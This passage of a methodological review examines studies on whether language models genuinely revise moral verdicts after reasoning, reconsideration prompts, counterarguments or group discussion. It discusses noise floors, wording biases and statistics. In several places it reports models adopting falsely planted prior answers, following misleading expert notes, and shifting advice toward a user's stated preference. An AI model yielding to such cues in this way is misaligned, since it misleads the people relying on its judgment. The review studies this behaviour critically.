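Persistence is harder to define for a model than for a person. Reflection in a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so a fresh prompt with only the original dilemma should produce the original probabilities, even if the model revised its stance within the conversation. A more useful test is to start a new conversation that includes the model's reasons but not its verdict. If the shift reappears, the reasons are enough to produce it. If it doesn't, the earlier change may have come from the request to reflect or from the model repeating a conclusion it had already written.

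The model should also respond to good reasons more than to bad ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their persuasion cues mix new moral evidence with its "rhetorical packaging". A researcher can separate the two by writing each reason in a plain and an emphatic version. For the wedding speech, a relevant reason might be that your friend will use your answer to decide whether to pay for a speaking course, and an irrelevant one might be that the guests had fish for dinner. If the emphatic version of the fish reason moves the verdict as much as the plain version of the course reason, the model is responding to tone.

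The reasons should be clearly good or clearly bad. *Consistency Is Not Validity* compared the small model's choices between arguments with human ratings. Among pairs where the order of the arguments didn't affect its choice, the model agreed with people 93% of the time when the human preference was strongest, but only 55% when the ratings were close. During training, the model's judgments also rewarded words such as "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature measured. An argument may therefore persuade a model because it sounds firm, regardless of its quality.

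### Does subtracting the noise floor hide revision in hard cases?

A critic could object that the noise floor is highest on ambiguous dilemmas, where reflection is most needed. Subtracting the noise floor would then remove the changes researchers hope to find.

The objection is correct about flip rates. If a model judges an act permissible in half of its answers before reflection, the flip rate stays at 50% even if it judges the act permissible in every answer afterward.

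Comparing probabilities avoids this. A move from 50% to 90% is a shift of 40 points, with no floor to subtract. Shifts near 50% still take more runs to detect, because verdicts vary most there. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% on one dilemma takes about 385 runs per condition, compared with about 140 for a rise from 85% to 95%.

A model whose stance moves from near zero to clearly one side meets the definition of revision, although it had no earlier view to revise. Studies should separately report the number of scenarios in which the stance moved from one clear side to the other, because only those cases can help show whether reflection can correct a mistaken moral view.

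### No set of paraphrases is neutral

Another objection is that every wording of a question emphasises something, so an average over wordings depends on who wrote them and, as Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge, on how the analyst weights them.

A comparison of verdicts before and after reflection needs the same wordings in both conditions, but those wordings don't have to be perfectly neutral. If a loaded word adds five points to endorsement both times, it doesn't affect the measured change.

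But the cancellation can fail when reflection changes decisiveness. Suppose a model has a stance of 0.1, and every wording in the set pushes it towards rejection by 0.2, for a combined lean of −0.1. When s falls from 0.2 to 0.05, endorsement drops from 38% to 12%. If the wordings instead push equally hard towards approval, the same fall in s raises endorsement from 82% to almost 100%. A researcher using the first set of wordings would report that reflection made the model stricter, and one using the second would report that it made the model more permissive, even though the model's stance didn't change.

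Researchers can limit this problem by having different people write separate sets of wordings and by publishing the shift for each form. If the estimated shift is positive in every form, no choice of weights can make the average negative. If the forms disagree, researchers can calculate which weights would change the conclusion. For example, if reflection raises endorsement by 12 points when the model answers with a letter and lowers it by 3 points when it answers "yes" or "no", the average is positive unless the yes/no form gets at least 80% of the weight. Readers can then decide whether that weighting is plausible.

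## Verdicts with and without explicit reasoning

According to research by the psychologist Joshua Greene, people who deliberate give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, favouring the greatest overall good even when that means harming someone. In *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) looked for the same effect in language models by comparing OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, with GPT-4o, which doesn't. They concluded that reasoning produces a "utilitarian turn".

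The two models differ in much more than reasoning, so this comparison could show at most that they tend to give different verdicts, not that either had revised a view. Himmelreich's replication casts doubt on even that difference for one of the two dilemmas.

### Refusals that looked like a moral view

Pfeffer and colleagues sent each model the same prompt 1,000 times for each dilemma. The prompt for the first dilemma, the trolley problem, began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" It then asked for "Yes" or "No" and the number of people who would die.

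Himmelreich repeated this test with o3-mini and o3 as the reasoning models, because OpenAI had retired o1-mini. The reasoning models again said "Yes" more often than GPT-4o. But the prompt names the dilemma without describing it, asks for personal advice and always lists "Yes" first. He changed these features one at a time and ran each version 100 times. The table shows how often each model said "Yes".

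| Model | Original prompt | "No" listed first | Dilemma described | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

GPT-4o said "Yes" to pulling the lever 14% of the time and "No" 17% of the time. The other 69% of its replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. The "Yes" share would be 14% if all of these counted as "No" and 83% if they all counted as "Yes", a range too wide to show whether GPT-4o leaned for or against pulling the lever.

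Himmelreich attributes the refusals to safety training and says the request for advice triggered them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version that describes the dilemma also asks for advice ("Should I pull the lever?"), and GPT-4o answered "Yes" every time. The refusals apparently occurred only when the prompt both asked for advice and named the dilemma without describing it.

The "No" answers disappeared along with the refusals. In the "permissible" version, this could be because the question is different. Someone may think you are allowed to pull the lever without thinking you should. The described version keeps the original question, so it is better evidence that GPT-4o leaned towards pulling the lever all along.

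GPT-4o mini also said "Yes" 100% of the time without reasoning, and Himmelreich cites this as evidence against the utilitarian turn. But he notes that the model still said "Yes" on the trolley problem after he reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No". Its answers may therefore reflect a bias towards the word "Yes", so they are weak evidence for or against the utilitarian turn.

The apparent difference in moral leaning on the trolley problem came from the prompt. The reasoning models did answer more consistently across the four versions than GPT-4o, but other differences between the models could explain this.

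### The difference that remains on the footbridge

In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people from the trolley is to push someone off a bridge into its path. The next table again gives the share of "Yes" answers, with refusals in brackets where they were common.

| Model | Original prompt | "No" listed first | Dilemma described | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
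| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 2% (86%) | 2% (52%) | 71% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 5% (55%) | 6% (28%) | 43% (30%) | 9% |

The original prompt reveals little about the reasoning models because they refused so often. Listing "No" first turned many of these refusals into "No" answers, which rose from 12% to 46% for o3-mini and from 40% to 66% for o3.

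When the prompt described the dilemma, the reasoning models often endorsed pushing the person, while GPT-4o almost always answered "No". Even if all of o3's refusals were counted as "No", the gap would still be 43 percentage points. This part of the original finding holds, and Himmelreich thinks the original prompt made the difference look much smaller than it is.

The pattern still depends on the wording and the model. GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, gave the highest share of "Yes" answers of any result on this dilemma. It also answered "Yes" slightly more often than either reasoning model on the original prompt. To find out what reasoning contributes, researchers have to compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

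### Switching reasoning on in the same model

Madur did this with five models and 100 scenarios, asking each question three times per mode. The prompt asked for a verdict first, then a confidence rating, the ethical framework behind the verdict, and two or three sentences of reasons. With reasoning off, each model therefore gave its verdict before writing any reasons. The table shows how often the majority verdict differed between modes.

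| Model | Average reasoning tokens per call | Verdicts changed (95% interval) | Framework labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% (0–3%) | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% (2–11%) | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% (0–3%) | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 912 | 8% (3–14%) | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% (4–15%) | 15% |

Three of the intervals exclude zero, but this doesn't establish that reasoning had an effect, because a flip rate can't be negative and some verdicts would change even between two sets of runs in the same mode.

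Madur didn't compare two such sets, but his repeat runs give a rough idea of what the comparison would show. The next table applies the formulas for repeat runs and majority votes to his least stable case, in which the verdict on 7 of the 100 scenarios varied across the three runs.

| Probability of the less likely answer (q) | Unsteady scenarios needed for 7 to vary | Majority verdicts expected to change by chance |
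|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4.7 |

Sampling alone would therefore change at most about five majority verdicts on average, and fewer in a steadier model. That is enough to explain the one change each in Claude and Gemini, and could also explain most of GPT-5.5's six. The eight changes in DeepSeek and nine in Qwen are harder to explain by chance. Even if the verdicts on ten scenarios were coin tosses, two sets of runs would differ on eight or more only about 5% of the time, and on nine or more about 1% of the time.

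Reasoning probably changed some of DeepSeek's and Qwen's verdicts, but their underlying leanings may have shifted only slightly. Madur ran both models at temperature 0, where even a tiny shift can reverse a verdict. Temperature 0 also makes a model produce nearly the same reasoning each time, so three runs provide little more evidence than one.

The 100 scenarios included ten pairs with the same content in different words, and no model changed its verdict on more than one pair in either mode. Across all five models and both modes, rewording changed the verdict in 6 of 100 comparisons (6%), and switching reasoning on changed it in 25 of 499 (5%). On this evidence, reasoning changed verdicts about as often as rewording did, though the rewording figure is imprecise because it comes from only ten pairs.

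The models also reasoned for very different lengths. Claude averaged 33 tokens, only a sentence or two, so its 1% flip rate is weak evidence of how longer reflection would affect its verdicts. Length doesn't fully explain the differences, since GPT-5.5 changed more verdicts than Gemini with far less reasoning. The settings weren't equivalent either. Madur switched GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to medium effort, but Gemini from minimal to low, and Gemini's minimal setting still allows a little reasoning.

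The study used one question form throughout, so its results can't separate a change of stance from a change in decisiveness or response-form bias. They are good evidence that short reasoning leaves most verdicts on these scenarios unchanged, but they can't show which of the few changes were revisions.

### Agreement on disputed scenarios

Madur also examined whether reasoning makes different models agree more. On 79 scenarios, all five models gave the same majority verdict with reasoning off. On the other 21, the average number of model pairs that agreed, out of ten, rose from 5.4 with reasoning off to 6.7 with reasoning on.

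Regression to the mean could explain at least part of the rise. He selected these 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed, and some of that disagreement would disappear in a second set of runs even without reasoning. Four of the 79 unanimous scenarios lost their unanimity. Over all 100 scenarios, the share of agreeing pairs rose only from about 90% to 91.5%.

He cautions that the result for the disputed scenarios (p = 0.026) wouldn't survive a correction for the roughly 20 comparisons in his study.

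He also has little data for his finding that reasoning makes verdicts more consistent when a person's race, religion or other characteristics change. He tested ten sets of three scenarios. With reasoning, the number of inconsistent sets fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen.

He also concludes that reasoning changes the stated ethical framework more often than the verdict. But the framework labels also varied more between identical runs, differing on 4 to 22 scenarios, compared with 0 to 7 for verdicts. Much of the extra change in the labels could therefore be noise.

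### Giving the explanation before the verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four models to explain before giving a verdict, and compared the results with those from their usual format, in which the verdict comes first. In another condition, they kept the verdict first but moved the instructions from the user message to the system message. This change adds no reflection, so it can serve as a control. The table gives the share of verdicts on 100 unaltered Reddit posts that differed from those in the usual format.

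| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% |

Verdicts changed on more than a fifth of everyday conflicts when the models explained their reasoning first, but moving the same instructions to the system message changed almost as many. The first figure alone therefore doesn't show that reasoning changed the models' minds. The averages also include GPT-4.1, which reacted much more strongly to the system message. For the other three models combined, the figures are 23% for explanation first and 17% for the control, so reasoning may have a modest effect, but 100 posts per model are too few to measure it precisely.

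The distribution of verdicts also changed more in the control, where the instructions moved to the system message. In the usual format, 71.0% of verdicts blamed only one party. This fell to 67.2% when the explanation came first and rose to 78.8% in the control. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that deliberating before committing to a verdict reduces exclusive blame. The fall is consistent with that, but it is only about half the size of the rise in the control.

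They also conclude that protocol is the largest source of verdict changes in their study, ahead of changes to the story. This is uncertain because the protocol tests underrepresented verdicts that blame the other party, which are by far the steadiest. Those made up more than half of the full collection, but the tests used equal numbers of posts from four categories of GPT-4.1's verdicts, including the two that change most easily ("everyone at fault" and "no one at fault").

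This selection could have a large effect. Across the full collection, changes to the story flipped 12.4% of verdicts. Weighting the flip rates reported for the four categories equally would raise this to about 36%. Those category rates are too high to be consistent with the overall figure, but even if they were scaled down, their average would be close to the protocol results. The noise floors of 3.9% to 13.4% also come from the full collection and are probably too low for these posts.

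### Whether reasoning makes verdicts steadier

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also ran the protocol tests on four reasoning models. Their full sample for these tests has 1,200 texts, made up of the 100 unaltered posts and 1,100 altered versions. Over the whole sample, changing the protocol flipped 19.4% of the reasoning models' verdicts:

- o3-mini: 17.2%
- Claude with extended thinking: 18.3%
- DeepSeek R1: 18.7%
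- QwQ-32B: 22.9%

These rates show that verdicts still depend on the protocol when models reason explicitly. They don't show whether reasoning reduces that dependence, because the 22.8% and 22.5% for the other models cover only the 100 unaltered posts. The two groups also consist of different models, so a fair test would again require the same model with reasoning on and off.

The researchers used a language model to search 9,831 reasoning texts, from the three models whose reasoning is visible, for places where a model checked its conclusion or considered an alternative. It found such checking in 45.8% of the texts. When a model checked itself under all three protocols, its verdicts matched across them only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did.

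Hard cases probably cause both the checking and the disagreement, so it doesn't follow that checking makes a model less stable. When one model checked its conclusion on a scenario, the other models did so 85.2% of the time. Signs of reconsideration in the text are therefore poor evidence of revision. QwQ-32B often wrote "but wait" and went back over its alternatives, yet its verdicts were the least stable of the four models.

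### How far reasoning moves the stance

Huang comes closest to measuring a change of stance directly. He used his rating forms on 18 dilemmas at several reasoning settings. A positive stance favours the broadly utilitarian course, which causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good.

Asking a model to reason didn't guarantee that it did. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls and Claude Sonnet 5 used none on 99.1%. At another setting, Sonnet 4.6 could use up to 8,000 reasoning tokens but typically used seven.

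These failed attempts happen to provide a noise floor, because the setting changed but the models produced almost no reasoning. The next table compares them with settings that produced more reasoning. Huang reports the 0.06 for Opus 5, and the other figures are averages of the changes in the stances he lists for each dilemma, on his scale from −1 to +1.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Average change, ignoring direction | Average change towards the utilitarian course |
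|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | None to high | 0.29 | +0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None to high | 0.20 | +0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | None to high | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off to an 8,000-token limit | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off to an 8,000-token limit | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off to maximum | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off to maximum | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off to low (almost no reasoning) | 0.04 | +0.02 |
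| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off to low (almost no reasoning) | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Opus 5's change of 0.06 is only slightly larger than the 0.02 to 0.04 seen with almost no reasoning. That range comes from other Claude models, so the comparison is approximate, but maximum reasoning evidently changed Opus 5's views on these dilemmas very little.

The three GPT models moved much further, and on average towards the utilitarian course. This is better evidence for a utilitarian turn than the original comparison between o1-mini and GPT-4o, because each model is compared with itself and the ratings don't depend on the words "Yes" and "No". The shift is clearest in Luna, whose ratings moved in that direction on 15 of the 18 dilemmas. If we treat the dilemmas as independent, a rough 95% interval for Luna's average shift runs from +0.09 to +0.28, while the interval for GPT-5.5 just includes zero. Some pairs of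 dilemmas are versions of the same story, so the true uncertainty is greater.

The Claude models show no such shift, so any shift toward utilitarian verdicts seems to depend on the model rather than being a general result of reasoning.

The most striking changes were in GPT-5.4 mini's stance on two versions of a dilemma named "medicine". Its stance went from −0.28 to +0.66 on one and from −0.32 to +0.67 on the other, and was just above zero on both at the low reasoning setting. A more decisive answer style or fuller use of the rating scale couldn't by itself move a stance across zero. These two cases are the strongest candidates for revision in the studies that switch reasoning on, but without a control text we can't tell whether the moral content of the reasoning caused the change.

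These were the only two such reversals among the 126 combinations of model and dilemma in the first seven rows of the table, if a stance of at least 0.25 in either direction counts as a clear side. Luna's stance on the same two versions also rose, from −0.02 to +0.51 and from −0.09 to +0.41, but Luna had almost no initial lean to revise.

### Changes in bias that look like changes of view

Reasoning had a larger effect on some response-form biases. Huang found that, with the answers in their usual order, reasoning reduced the apparent bias towards "no" from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5, from −0.74 to −0.42 in Haiku 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Opus 5.

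A study that asked only one question could easily mistake a weaker bias for revision. If z is the stance measure and b is the bias, the probability of endorsing an act on "Do you approve?" is (1 + z + b) / 2. If Sonnet 4.5's stance stayed the same, the weaker bias alone would raise its endorsement rate on that question by about 34 percentage points and lower it by the same amount on "Do you oppose?". For Opus 5, the shift would be about 14 points each way, even though its stance barely changed.

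Reasoning can reduce a model's average bias while leaving it just as easy to tip when it is undecided. For Haiku 4.5, the estimated push towards the word "no" fell by 59% with reasoning, but the model also became more decisive, by a similar factor. In Huang's equations, the bias on a dilemma where the model has no lean depends only on the ratio of the two. That bias would be about −0.50 without reasoning and −0.54 with it, though the estimate with reasoning is uncertain. The average bias fell because the push now affects a narrower range of dilemmas around zero lean.

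Reasoning can also weaken one bias and leave another in place. In Sonnet 4.6, the bias towards the last option almost disappeared at maximum reasoning, from −0.13 to −0.02, but the bias towards the word "no" showed no detectable change. Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, while the model's behaviour was drifting, so part of this difference may come from the delay.

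A bias can change without showing up in the usual yes/no test, as Luna's did. Its pull towards the affirmative answer, measured with lettered options, fell from +0.42 without reasoning to +0.32 at the low setting and +0.22 at the high setting. Its apparent bias on the yes/no questions stayed nearly the same, at −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09 respectively.

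## Requests to reconsider, counterarguments and group discussion

When researchers ask a model to reconsider, its first verdict is usually in its context when it answers again. This is closer to how people rethink a judgment than switching on a reasoning mode is. But the second prompt is also longer than the first, and the added text often favours one side.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) measured whether models follow good corrections more often than bad ones. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks for moral advice. The table shows the controls used in these two studies and in two introduced earlier.

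| Study | Model sees its first verdict | Repeat runs | Varied wording | Neutral extra text | Pressure in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Koch | Yes, as a reminder | Yes, for the first judgment | Two rewordings of 16 dilemmas, first judgment only | A reminder with no argument | Yes |
| Kim and Flanigan | No | No | Six wordings of the cue | No | Yes |
| Tennant and colleagues | Usually | No | No, but order and number of turns vary | A remark about the weather | Yes |
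| Keshmirian and colleagues | Yes, during the discussion | Three per condition | No | No | No |

### Instructions that name the goal

The oldest line of work on reconsideration, moral self-correction, goes back to *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2023). The method was attractive because it needed no human feedback, only a general instruction such as "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes."

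Liu and colleagues repeated such instructions for 5 or 10 rounds and found that performance improved and then levelled off, which they call convergence. Performance on multiple-choice tasks typically levelled off after the first round. Free-text tasks took longer, and making text less toxic took about six rounds on average. The model's uncertainty also fell from round to round.

These results provide little evidence about moral revision. Three of the six tasks, such as locating objects in a picture, have nothing to do with morality. The other three measure whether the model avoids stereotypes, produces less toxic text or resists attempts to get around its safety training. Unlike a dilemma, each of these has a result the researchers regard as better, and they can ask for it in the instruction. A model that then gives a less biased answer may only be following the instruction.

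Another experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this reading. They inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8 of the detoxification task, and the model's internal activity immediately shifted towards toxicity, although every earlier instruction had pushed the other way. If the earlier rounds had led the model to a considered view, one contrary instruction shouldn't have undone it so easily.

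The first instruction also came with the original question, before the model had answered. On the stereotype and safety tasks, performance peaked in that first round and then stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from a better first answer rather than from later correction.

To study revision with this method, a researcher would need an instruction that doesn't favour any verdict, such as "Think about this case again and give your verdict." The researcher would also need to check whether the fall in uncertainty means only that the model has become more decisive.

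### What a reminder does without an argument

Wang and Koch tested how much a reminder of its first verdict influences a model by making the reminder false. They picked a rating from 1 to 7 that the model did not prefer and presented it in one of three ways, without giving any argument for it. The table shows how often the model then gave that rating a higher probability than its original choice.

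| Model | "Note that your previous answer was X" | "Consider position X when answering" | "Some people think position X is reasonable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 76% | 29% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 97% | 30% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 42% | 73% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 54% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 85% | 7% |

When the prompt falsely reminded GPT-4o that it had given a particular rating, the model adopted that rating in nine cases out of ten. In a normal study the reminder is true, so the same effect would favour the first verdict and make the model look steadier than it is. The newer models were much less sensitive to the false reminder.

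The exact wording mattered for some models. On a subset of 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the planted rating 81% of the time after the full reminder, but only 11% of the time after "An earlier response to this question was: X." Wang and Koch pooled results from four models and found that the word "your" accounted for most of the effect. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini reacted about equally to all versions.

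The much weaker framing effect reported in newer models holds for the reminder but not for the instruction to "consider" a position, which led GPT-5.4 to adopt the position 85% of the time. The model may have treated this instruction as an order to answer that way. A researcher who asks a model to "consider the view that lying is permissible here" could get the same result and mistake compliance with an instruction for a change made after reflection.

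Wang and Koch also tested whether models keep the positions they adopt. In a follow-up, they gave each model an argument for its original choice. Seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of their adopted positions, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. Wang and Koch compare this persistence to that of people who defend a view because they have committed to it. However, the follow-up was a separate call that repeated the planted rating in the same words, so the models may have yielded to the same cue again without any lasting commitment.

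### How arguments move the whole distribution

In their main experiment, Wang and Koch reminded models of their actual first rating and then presented an argument for a different one. They had the probability of each of the seven ratings before and after the argument, so they could detect changes that comparing only the two verdicts would miss.

They measured how far the average rating moved towards the position in the argument:

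M = direction × (average rating after − average rating before)

The direction is +1 if the argument favours a higher rating and −1 if it favours a lower one. Dividing M by the gap between the first rating and the advocated one gives the share of that gap the model closed. If a model starts at 6, reads an argument for 2 and ends with an average of 5.5, then M is 0.5 and the share is 12.5%.

When the argument was for a rating at least four steps from a model's initial rating, six of the eight models moved between 7% and 24% of the way toward it. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved 28% of the way and Qwen-2.5 moved 38%. A model that starts at one end of the scale would have to move at least half of the way to reach the midpoint, so on average the opposing arguments softened the models' ratings without reversing them.

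The next table compares arguments for ratings three and four steps away, which used almost exactly the same dilemmas. The figures are in percentage points of probability.

| Model | Gain for the advocated rating, 3 steps | Change in the first rating, 3 steps | Gain for the advocated rating, 4 steps | Change in the first rating, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 19.3 | 0.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 4.7 | 16.9 |
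| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 38.9 | 0.2 | 34.5 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 33.8 | 53.8 | 15.6 | 34.4 |

When the argument was for a rating four steps from Claude Sonnet 4.5's first one, the model almost never adopted it, but the probability of its first rating changed by an average of 34.5 points. A researcher who counted only moves to the argument's rating would conclude that the argument had no effect. Counting every departure from the first rating would instead show many changes of mind, though most may have been small moves on the same side of the scale.

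Wang and Koch conclude that models accept nearby views and resist those beyond a certain distance, about four steps in several of the newer models. For GPT-5.4, that apparent limit may instead be resistance to changing sides. The number of arguments at each distance implies that the study counted the midpoint, 4, as an opposing position. For a model that starts at 7, an argument three steps away is therefore for a neutral rating, while one four steps away is for the other side. GPT-5.4 started at an end of the scale on 49 of its 62 dilemmas. On those dilemmas, four steps was the shortest distance that meant changing sides.

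Some trials probably produced real reversals. Qwen-3.7-Max gave its preferred rating a probability of nearly 100%, so an average gain of 15.6 percentage points at four steps means it switched completely in about 10 of 64 trials, each time to the opposite side of the midpoint. These switches are good candidates for a change of stance, though a one-sided argument could have produced them without any reflection on the case as a whole.

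The changes in the first rating are measured without regard to direction, so even random variation counts as change. The rewording check provides a rough baseline for that variation. Rewording a dilemma changed the probability of the model's preferred rating by a median of 8 to 13 points in the three GPT models that Wang and Koch tested, and by a median of zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.7-Max. The average change after an opposing argument was 28 to 38 points in these five models. Medians and averages aren't directly comparable, but rewording alone seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

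Argument quality could also explain the effect of distance, since a convincing case may be harder to write for a distant position. Wang and Koch had a language model rate how persuasive and clear each argument was. Adjusting for these ratings, length and tone changed the estimated effect by no more than 19% in any model. They also obtained five new sets of arguments for 20 dilemmas, and the effect kept its direction in 19 of 20 tests.

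### Whether models follow good corrections more than bad ones

Kim and Flanigan compared good corrections with bad ones, using 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS, a benchmark with an answer key, and 1,000 factual questions. Before each question they placed a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most people chose a particular answer. That answer matched the key in half of the cases and contradicted it in the rest.

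They calculated two rates. The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of initially wrong answers that became right after a helpful note. The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of initially right answers that became wrong after a misleading one. Their ratio is the compliance asymmetry:

A = BCR / HCR

A model that follows helpful notes more than misleading ones has an A above 1. The table gives averages over nine models for the most strongly worded notes.

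| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the key without a note | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Right answers that became wrong (HCR) | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Wrong answers that became right (BCR) | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Average A | 1.58 | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models respond to moral pressure regardless of its direction. The first row undermines this conclusion, because every question had two options and the accuracy of 50.3% is about what guessing would achieve. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, the labels "helpful" and "misleading" are arbitrary with respect to those answers, and the model should follow both kinds of note equally often. Even a model with firm and sensible moral views would have an A of about 1 here.

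The models often agreed with one another, so they weren't simply guessing. Judging by the sample sizes, at least seven of the nine gave the same answer on 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions, or 67%. Independent coin tosses would produce that much agreement on only 18% of questions. But on those 1,349 questions, the models' answers matched the answer key only 51% of the time.

Possible causes include a mistake in converting the questions to a two-option format and a shared tendency among the models to choose one letter. For example, if all the models tend to answer A whatever the question, half of these answers would match the key, because the researchers made each letter correct equally often. Both the helpful and the misleading notes would then give B as the correct answer, so the model would react to them in the same way.

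The factual result is also less secure than it looks from the averages. Three of the nine models had an A below 1 on factual questions, and GPT-4o's value of 3.26 raised the average considerably. The difference between the factual and moral averages was barely significant (one-sided p = 0.049).

When the models wrote one or two sentences of reasoning before answering, the share of moral answers that changed rose to about 51% in both directions. With no limit on length, GPT-4o changed 56% of its initially "right" moral answers after a misleading expert endorsement, compared with 10% without reasoning. Models may use the extra text to argue for the claim in the note. But Kim and Flanigan don't report how often reasoning changes an answer when there is no note, so some of the rise could come from reasoning itself or from the different answer format.

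By contrast, telling the models not to conform to outside opinion reduced both rates to about 17%. Since the key can't distinguish good moral corrections from bad ones, neither result shows whether these prompts improved the models' judgment.

### The order and timing of reasons

Tennant and colleagues tested whether models' advice stayed the same when only irrelevant features of a conversation changed, a test that needs no answer key. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI system might face, each with one reason for an action and one against it. A simulated user gave the two reasons in either order, in one message or two, and then asked what to do.

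Four models took part: GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model scored their advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to +1 ("definitely do it"). Its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time.

Reversing the order of the two reasons flipped the advice between for and against in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons across two messages, with everything else the same, flipped it in 10% to 24%. Tennant and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0 with a single seed and did not repeat the conversations, so some of these flips could be noise. Errors by the scoring model could explain more of them when the advice was close to neutral.

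However, noise can't easily explain the direction of the order effect. When the two reasons came in separate messages, all four models leaned towards the one they had read last. Order had no significant effect when both reasons were in the same message.

This tendency is a problem for any study that presents a counterargument after the first verdict. The counterargument always comes last, and the model may move towards it for that reason alone. A researcher could test this by presenting the argument for the original verdict last in half of the trials. If the model moves towards whichever argument comes last, its final verdict depends on the order and isn't a considered response to both arguments.

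The study also varied what the user added later. A remark about the weather did not change the models' advice, which is reassuring, though such a remark is easy to ignore. Relevant new considerations changed the advice by up to 0.66 on everyday dilemmas. In one example, a guest was deciding whether to expose a resort's unethical practices, and the new information was that the guest had no WiFi and would leave in two hours.

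Models therefore passed a basic test of responsiveness. But new facts change the case the model is judging, so advice that changes because the guest has no WiFi doesn't show that the model has revised its view about exposing wrongdoing.

On the dilemmas about AI systems, new reasons against an action lowered Claude Opus 4.6's support for it, but new reasons in favour raised that support by an average of only 0.15. This could reflect caution about risky actions by AI, or the new reasons in favour may have been weaker than those against. Tennant and colleagues did not measure how persuasive either set of reasons was.

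In another version, the user said early on which choice they preferred, and a fixed question, "Well, what do you think you should do?", replaced the model's first reply. The GPT and Gemini models' advice moved towards the user's preference by an average of 0.04 to 0.13, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude showed no significant shift. The model had no earlier verdict to revise, so the result measures how a stated preference influences advice.

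### Discussion among copies of one model

Keshmirian and colleagues report the clearest overall shift towards one kind of verdict. They tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and two reasoning models, Qwen3 and QwQ. Copies of a model working in groups of two or three rated harmful acts that benefit more people as more acceptable than copies working alone did. The researchers call this a "utilitarian boost".

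They estimated the effect with a model for ordered ratings:

logit P(rating ≤ k) = κₖ − β × group + dilemma effects

Here κₖ sets how common each rating is, and "group" is 1 for a discussion and 0 for a copy working alone. A positive β means higher ratings in groups. Across all the dilemmas, β was 0.31, with a standard error of 0.046. It was 0.59 for personal dilemmas, where someone harms a person directly, such as by pushing them. Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as those about flipping a switch.

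On this scale, a β of 0.31 multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by 1.36, and a β of 0.59 multiplies them by about 1.8. If a model working alone rated an act 5 or higher 30% of the time, discussion would raise this to about 37% with the smaller β and 44% with the larger.

Sampling noise probably doesn't explain shifts this large, since the researchers ran every trial three times and used many dilemmas. Their standard errors are probably too small, though, because copies that have just agreed with each other give similar ratings and the statistical model doesn't group ratings from the same discussion. If all three copies in a group always gave the same rating, the standard error could be up to 1.7 times as large. Even then, an overall effect of 0.31 would be almost four standard errors from zero.

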